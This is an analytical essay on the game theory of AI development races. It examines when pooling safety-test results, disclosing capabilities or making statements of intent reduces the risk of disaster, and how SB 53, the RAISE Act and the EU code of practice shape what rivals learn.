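| Private, the benefit is shared (cutoff 0.155) | 4.7% | 48.9% |
| Pooled estimates | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Pooling nearly halves the risk of disaster compared with the race for profit, with hardly any loss of safe deployments. Developers that share the benefit can reduce the risk almost as much by being more cautious, but they leave more safe systems unused.

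With weaker tests, disclosure can raise the risk of disaster instead of lowering it. Suppose each test gives either a reassuring or an alarming result and is right 70 per cent of the time. After one reassuring result, the chance of danger is 30 per cent, which is too high to deploy, so under private information there is an equilibrium in which nobody deploys. If the developers disclose their results and both are reassuring, the chance of danger is 16 per cent, and both deploy. Compared with that equilibrium, disclosure raises the overall chance of disaster from zero to 4.5 per cent. It also raises the chance of a safe deployment from zero to 24.5 per cent, and each developer gains 0.065 on average. People who would suffer from a disaster but get none of the profit might reasonably prefer that the developers kept their results private.

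Pooling test results tends to prevent disasters when one reassuring result is enough for a developer to deploy, because a worrying result from the other developer can stop the deployment. Pooling adds risk when developers need more reassurance than their own tests can give. Developers follow cutoffs in both cases.

These calculations assume that the developers' errors are independent. If both developers used the same flawed test, two estimates of 0.3 would still mean a 30 per cent chance of danger. If the developers treated the estimates as independent, they would calculate a 16 per cent chance and deploy by mistake.

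They also assume that developers hold back together if the pooled estimate is bad. When the estimate is 0.5, a developer that deploys loses 1.5 on average if its rival holds back, but gains 0.5 if its rival is certain to deploy. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are therefore both equilibria. A small doubt about the rival no longer rules out mutual deployment, so shared evidence of danger helps only if developers also expect one another to hold back.

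Sharing may also change how much developers test. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2021), in *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, find that competition makes researchers experiment less before they act. When researchers are uncertain whether a breakthrough is feasible, sharing experimental results can lead to more experimentation and higher welfare than keeping them private. This would be a further benefit of disclosure if the experiments were safety tests, but their model concerns feasibility, not harm to third parties.

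### Reports that reveal both danger and capability

In the solved race, a developer that learns its rival's capability knows better how hard it must compete, but not how dangerous a given level of precaution is. Pooling danger estimates, by contrast, changes what both developers believe about that danger, and an alarming estimate gives both a reason to be more cautious.

A single report may do both. If a leading developer publishes an evaluation showing that its new system can carry out serious cyberattacks, rivals learn that such systems are dangerous and also that the leader has one ready. Suppose a rival in the deployment game has a danger estimate of 0.25 and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the leader would hold back a dangerous system. The report raises the rival's estimate to 0.35, but the leader's readiness lowers its confidence in the leader's restraint to 40 per cent. The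 rival's gain from deploying is:

| | Confidence in the leader's restraint: 95% | Confidence in the leader's restraint: 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Danger estimate 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Danger estimate 0.35 | −0.68 | 0.09 |

The rival holds back before the report but deploys after it, even though it now thinks the system is more dangerous. If it had learned only about the danger, it would still have held back, and with more reason. A rule that published the findings about danger without revealing whose system they came from, or how close it was to release, would avoid much of this problem.

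## Who would reveal capability unasked, and what a disclosure rule changes

A disclosure rule changes a race only if developers would otherwise keep their capabilities private. A developer that gains by being thought strong, and can prove that it is, has a reason to publish its results without being required to. Weaker developers then face pressure to do the same.

### Why silence can give a developer away

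Suppose a developer's capability is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, it can prove its level by letting outsiders test its systems, and it always gains when its rival thinks it is stronger. If no developer revealed its level, the rival would expect a level of 3 on average, so a developer at level 5 would gain by proving its level. Once the rival knows that a developer at level 5 would have done so, it expects a silent developer to be at 2.5 on average, so a developer at level 4 reveals its level too. The average among silent developers then falls to 2, which leads a developer at level 3 to reveal its level, and then to 1.5, which leads one at level 2 to do the same. Only a developer at level 1 stays silent, so the rival can infer its level as well.

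Economists call this process *unravelling*. If it is complete, a law requiring disclosure changes nothing, because rivals have already worked out every developer's capability.

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, studied players who can make certifiable statements before a game, and gave sufficient conditions for all private information to come out. A certifiable statement is one that a player can make only if it is true. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, set out what this approach requires:

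- Every type wants its rivals to take it for a higher type.
- Every type can prove that its type is at least as high as it really is.

Rivals can then treat any vague statement as coming from the lowest type that could have made it. No type gains from being vague, since its rivals will at best believe the truth.

Hagenbach and colleagues extend the idea to games in which not all types want to look strong. They draw an arrow from one type to another whenever the first would gain by passing for the second. If the arrows never form a circle, every group of types contains at least one that no other type in the group wants to pass for. Sceptical rivals can then assume that a vague statement came from that type, and an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if each type has the right evidence.

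One way to rule out circles is a single-crossing condition. If a type gains by passing for a higher type instead of a lower one, every higher type must gain too. Athey's condition has the same form, but it concerns the actions a developer prefers, while this one concerns what a developer wants others to believe, so a race can satisfy Athey's condition without satisfying this one.

Hagenbach and colleagues cite a result of Van Zandt and Vives that full disclosure is an equilibrium in games of complements if higher actions by others always help a player or always hurt it. When developers' choices to cut corners are complements and corner-cutting hurts rivals, every developer wants to look careful, because its rivals will then be more careful too. If stronger developers cut fewer corners, the strongest therefore disclose first. When the choices are substitutes, a developer would rather look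 reckless, because its rival would respond by cutting fewer corners.

### What a developer wants its rival to believe

The solved race is less favourable. In the earlier example with enmity at 0.5, a developer of capability 1.0 was most reckless against an equal. Suppose that everyone knows the rival has this capability, and that it acts on what it believes about the developer. The developer then chooses its best reply, knowing its own true capability, with approximately these results:

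| Capability the rival attributes to the developer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's safety | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Developer's payoff if its true capability is 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Developer's payoff if its true capability is 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A developer with a capability of 1.2 gets 0.40 if the rival knows the truth. It would get 0.70 if the rival thought it had 1.6, because a rival that believes it is far behind takes more care and becomes easier to beat. It would get 1.00 if the rival thought it had only 0.4, because a rival that believes it is safely ahead takes even more care. The developer does worst when the rival believes the two are exactly level.

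The developer's payoff therefore falls and then rises as its rival believes it to be more capable, so the first condition for unravelling fails. If developers could prove their exact capability, full disclosure would still be an equilibrium in this example, because the rival could assume that a silent developer had a capability of 1.0, and no type would then do better by staying silent.

However, evidence about AI capabilities tends to prove only that a developer has at least a certain capability. Passing a hard test proves this, but failing it proves much less, because the developer may have held back its best system or let it underperform. A developer at 0.8 then has no evidence that one at 1.2 could not also produce. Full disclosure is no longer possible, because the stronger developer would copy whatever the weaker one did. Being mistaken for a developer at 0.8 raises its payoff from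 0.40 to 0.60.

At enmity 1, a developer gains nothing by looking strong. Its rival already takes no precautions against a stronger developer, and becomes more careful only if it thinks it is ahead. Unravelling would therefore have to start with the weakest developers proving their weakness, so that silence indicated strength. But it is difficult to prove what a developer cannot do. A disclosure rule faces the same difficulty if it relies on tests that developers run on themselves.

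Developers may still want to look strong for reasons outside the race, such as attracting customers, investors and staff. AI companies were publishing test results with new models before any law required it, but those results are also advertising, so publishing them does not show that the companies gain from informing their rivals.

### Sharing information before a contest

The case for staying silent is even stronger in races where the losers cannot recover what they spend. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) studies two firms in an all-pay auction. Each firm privately receives a signal about the value of winning, and the signals are independent. Before receiving them, the firms decide whether to commit to sharing them.

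In one version, the value of winning differs between firms and depends only on each firm's own signal. With these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a firm with a value of 0.8 expects a profit of 0.32 if neither firm shares, but only 0.23 if it alone shares. When it alone shares, its rival gives up if the rival's value is below about 0.29. Otherwise, competition uses up everything the firm could have gained by winning.

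Kovenock and colleagues prove that a firm does worse by sharing alone than by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does, even if it already knows its own value. In the example, strong firms lose the most by revealing themselves, with a loss of about 0.09 for a firm with a value of 0.8 and 0.06 for one with a value of 0.5. Unravelling therefore doesn't start if firms expect their rivals to stay silent.

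Full disclosure is also an equilibrium when firms decide whether to share after learning their values, but it is fragile. It requires each firm to assume that a silent rival's value exactly equals its own, and to compete as hard as it would against an equal. Every type is then indifferent between sharing and not sharing, so even a tiny cost of disclosure would stop firms from sharing.

Kovenock and colleagues also consider an industry-wide agreement under which each firm shares only if the other does. Its effects depend on what the firms know. In a *common-value* contest, winning is worth the same to both firms, and each has only part of the information about how much. If the common value is the average of two signals, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give:

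| | Total effort, neither shares | Total effort, both share | Profit per firm, neither shares | Profit per firm, both share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Common value | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 |

With independent values, sharing reveals which firm has more to gain. The weaker firm often gives up, which lets the stronger one reduce its effort. Average profits do not change, because the weaker firm now wins a quarter of the time, and this loss offsets the saving in effort. With a common value, sharing removes the only difference between the firms. Each then knows what the prize is worth and that its rival values it equally, so they compete away the whole value.

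Firms with independent values might therefore accept a mutual agreement to share information, while firms with a common value would refuse one. Kovenock and colleagues mostly have useful effort in mind, such as research that benefits the rest of the economy, so they count lower effort as a drawback of sharing. If the effort is dangerous, lower effort is a benefit. Mandatory sharing would reduce average effort without lowering profits when values are independent, but it would increase effort and lower profits when the value is common. Average risk could still change differently from average effort if risk is not linear in effort.

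An AI disclosure rule could inform rivals about both a laboratory's capability and the size of the prize. A report on how efficiently a laboratory trains its systems is mainly about that laboratory. If the laboratory reports that a new training method works much better than anyone had expected, rivals also learn that the prize is larger than they thought.

A mutual agreement to disclose helps only if each side can make its own disclosure depend on the other's. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies devices for doing this, and identifies cases where conditional disclosure achieves full cooperation but unconditional disclosure cannot. Such a device must keep the first party's information hidden until the second is bound to reveal its own.

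### When nobody can check the claim

Developers also state their intentions, which nobody can test. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer this, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

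Such statements require no resources to make, but they can still affect what happens. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two countries that each privately know how inclined they are to acquire new weapons. Nearly all types prefer that neither side arm, but a few would arm whatever the other did. Under some conditions, these few are enough to make an arms race certain.

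The following example, with three types of developer, shows how this happens. If both developers hold back, each gets 0. Holding back while the rival races costs a developer 100, and racing while the rival holds back brings it a gain of 1. Racing also has a cost that depends on the developer's type:

| Type | Share of developers | Cost of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | 5% | 0 |
| Nervous | 20% | 5 |
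| Calm | 75% | 20 |

Tough developers always race. A nervous developer would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. But because there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is tough, it would lose 5 on average by holding back and slightly less by racing, after counting the possible gain of 1. Nervous developers therefore race as well. Calm developers then face at least a 25 per cent chance of a racing rival and would lose at least 25 on average by holding back, so they race too. As a result, every developer races, although 95 per cent of them would have preferred to avoid a race.

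Suppose each developer first makes either a soft or a harsh statement. In one equilibrium, calm and tough developers speak softly and nervous ones speak harshly. If both speak softly, the calm developers hold back and the tough ones race. If one speaks softly and the other harshly, both race. If both speak harshly, both hold back, because each can infer that the other is nervous and not tough.

No type of developer gains by changing its statement. A tough developer sends a conciliatory message because it wants a calm rival to hold back. A nervous developer could do the same, but it would lose the chance to reach an understanding with another nervous one. Talk reduces the chance that both developers race from 100 to 32 per cent, and a calm developer's average loss falls from 20 to 9. In another 7.5 per cent of cases, a tough developer races while a calm one believes its message and holds back.

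In this equilibrium, the calmest and the toughest developers say the same thing, so statements are not monotone in the developer's type. A soft statement is therefore weak evidence about the speaker, and it reassures a rival only because tough developers are rare. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if types that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium with talk in which an arms race almost never happens. An equilibrium in which everyone ignores the talk also always exists.

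*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Words are unlikely to be enough to convince them. Patell and Guest worry that an adversary that expected such a threat might attack first.

One option Patell and Guest discuss is *tying hands*, which means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise, for instance by making the promise in public. They note that AI may change the balance of power so much that penalties that look large today no longer matter. If an aggressive government would lose 10 by breaking its promise but gain 100 by exploiting its lead, it can make the same promise as a peaceful government and wait. They also note that intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may want more once they have more power. Patell and Guest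 therefore also consider measures that would make the feared action difficult or impossible, though some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

They are more hopeful when adversaries are uncertain, because a modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. An adversary might doubt that a decisive lead is possible, or that the United States is about to gain one. Disclosing capabilities could remove these doubts. A test result that proves a large lead would make an adversary more certain of the danger it faces but give it no information about American intentions.

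### How quickly rivals find out

In a long race, a developer's capability keeps changing, so how quickly rivals notice also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk if both firms *pace*, which means keeping level with safety. If either gets ahead of safety, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

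Each firm's internal systems become visible to its rival, and start to earn profits, only after a lag of L. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts. The rival's threat to race in response still deters it, but less so as the lag grows.

The condition for restraint compares two values. Let racing have a speed of 1 and safety research a speed of g, and let r be the discount rate. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Measured relative to current profit, pacing forever is worth

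P = 1/[r − g(α − β)].

Suppose for simplicity that the hazard, or annual rate of disaster, is a constant λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The general formula that Fudenberg and Koh give for the value of secretly racing then reduces to

B(L) = (1 − E)/k + E/[k + β(1 − g)],

where k = r − α + βg + λ and E = exp(−kL). The first term covers the period in which the rival still paces, and the second covers the race that follows.

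When λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β) but below (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium if and only if B(L) is no greater than P. This holds up to some maximum lag L*. Below that range of hazards no lag is short enough, and above it every lag is. With r = 0.3, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, all measured per year, the range runs from 5 to 10 per cent a year, and the maximum lags are:

| Annual hazard | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
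|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium | 0.9 years | 2.0 years | 3.5 years | 6.1 years |

Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the technology is more dangerous, since a secret lead is worth less if disaster is likely to end the profits from it. Shortening the lag helps most at intermediate levels of danger. Even there it does not guarantee restraint, since Fudenberg and Koh show that joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

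They suggest that independent evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag. Their example is METR, a research organisation that in May 2026 published a pilot assessment of the risks from companies' internal AI agents. In the model, this deters racing only if rivals learn what the evaluators find.

The private information in this model also differs in kind from capability in the solved race. The firms start out equal, and each hides how fast it has been developing since. No firm has a privately drawn type that its strategy could increase with, so the result does not involve monotone strategies.

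Faster monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm cannot resume development after stopping, and that its rival notices the stop only after a random lag. The danger comes from advancing the technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, a long enough lag allows an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. If monitoring is fast enough and payoffs late in the race meet a certain condition, both always stop eventually. Each still prefers to stop second, so they may go too far, but Fudenberg and Koh show that the average excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

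The effect is less simple if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In one of their numerical examples, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 per cent. If lags are measured in multiples of the expected time to disaster under continued racing, the outcomes are:

| Average lag | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
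| 0.56 to 2.3 | Every firm races forever |
| Below 0.56 | Rational firms sometimes stop, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit |

When news is slow, a firm that has agreed to stop at a set date has little reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, because the wait would be long and dangerous. Faster news makes the wait shorter and less dangerous, so both firms prefer to wait and the agreement collapses. Stopping first and counting on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still. Even then, the protection is partial. At an average lag of 0.25, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 56 per cent.

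This reversal depends on trust being very low and stopping being permanent. A firm that could resume development after discovering its rival had continued would risk much less by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh leave that case to later work.

Secrecy can also slow a race down. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study firms that improve their inventions in secret until one of them patents. Waiting lets a firm improve its invention but risks letting its rival patent first. They find that firms wait longer on average when their progress is private than when it is public. A firm has an urgent reason to patent when it sees that its rival is close, but if it can't see this, it may still hope it has time.

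The two lines of work reach different conclusions largely because they differ on whether a rival can respond to the first move. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the race continues after a firm stops cooperating, so its rival can respond, and visibility makes that response quicker. In a patent race, the first move ends the contest before a rival can respond. Visibility should therefore encourage restraint more when a lead builds up gradually than when a single release decides the winner.

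### What current rules reveal, and to whom

Three recent sets of rules require or encourage AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The main provisions for the largest developers are:

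| | Made public | Sent to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments by the time a new model is released | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, and critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
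| EU code | Summaries of the framework and of reports on individual models, where needed to address systemic risks | The full framework, a full report on each model around the time of its release, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The public documents under these rules mainly concern safety practices and risks, so none of the rules is a pure capability rule like the one in the solved race. The documents can reveal capability indirectly, as the evaluation of cyberattacks does in the earlier example. But a summary may leave out the details that would show how large a lead is, and SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

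The timing also limits what rivals learn, because SB 53 requires the public report on a model only by its release, when rivals can start testing the model. The law therefore does little to shorten the lag in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which is the time a system spends in internal use. California does collect information about internal systems, but it goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to other developers.

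A confidential report to a regulator doesn't change rivals' beliefs, so it can't provoke a close rival or reassure a distant one, and the race models predict no direct effect from it. In the solved race, two developers that both report their capabilities this way still choose the same safety levels as they would under private information.

Disclosure to a regulator may still have indirect effects. A regulator that learns of a dangerous system can intervene, and a developer that expects this has a reason to be more careful whatever it believes about its rivals. This changes the payoffs of the race but not what developers know about one another. A regulator could also act as a go-between, for example by confirming to each developer that the others are keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable they are. In the model of pacing, such a confirmation would have much of the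 effect of full disclosure if developers trusted the regulator and it reported violations quickly.

Incident reports are closer to the deployment game's private information about danger than to information about capability. If only the authority sees them, developers cannot learn from one another's accidents. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the Office of Emergency Services, from 2027, to publish an annual report that anonymises and combines information about critical safety incidents. Developers can then learn about danger without learning about particular rivals, though they may have to wait up to a year.
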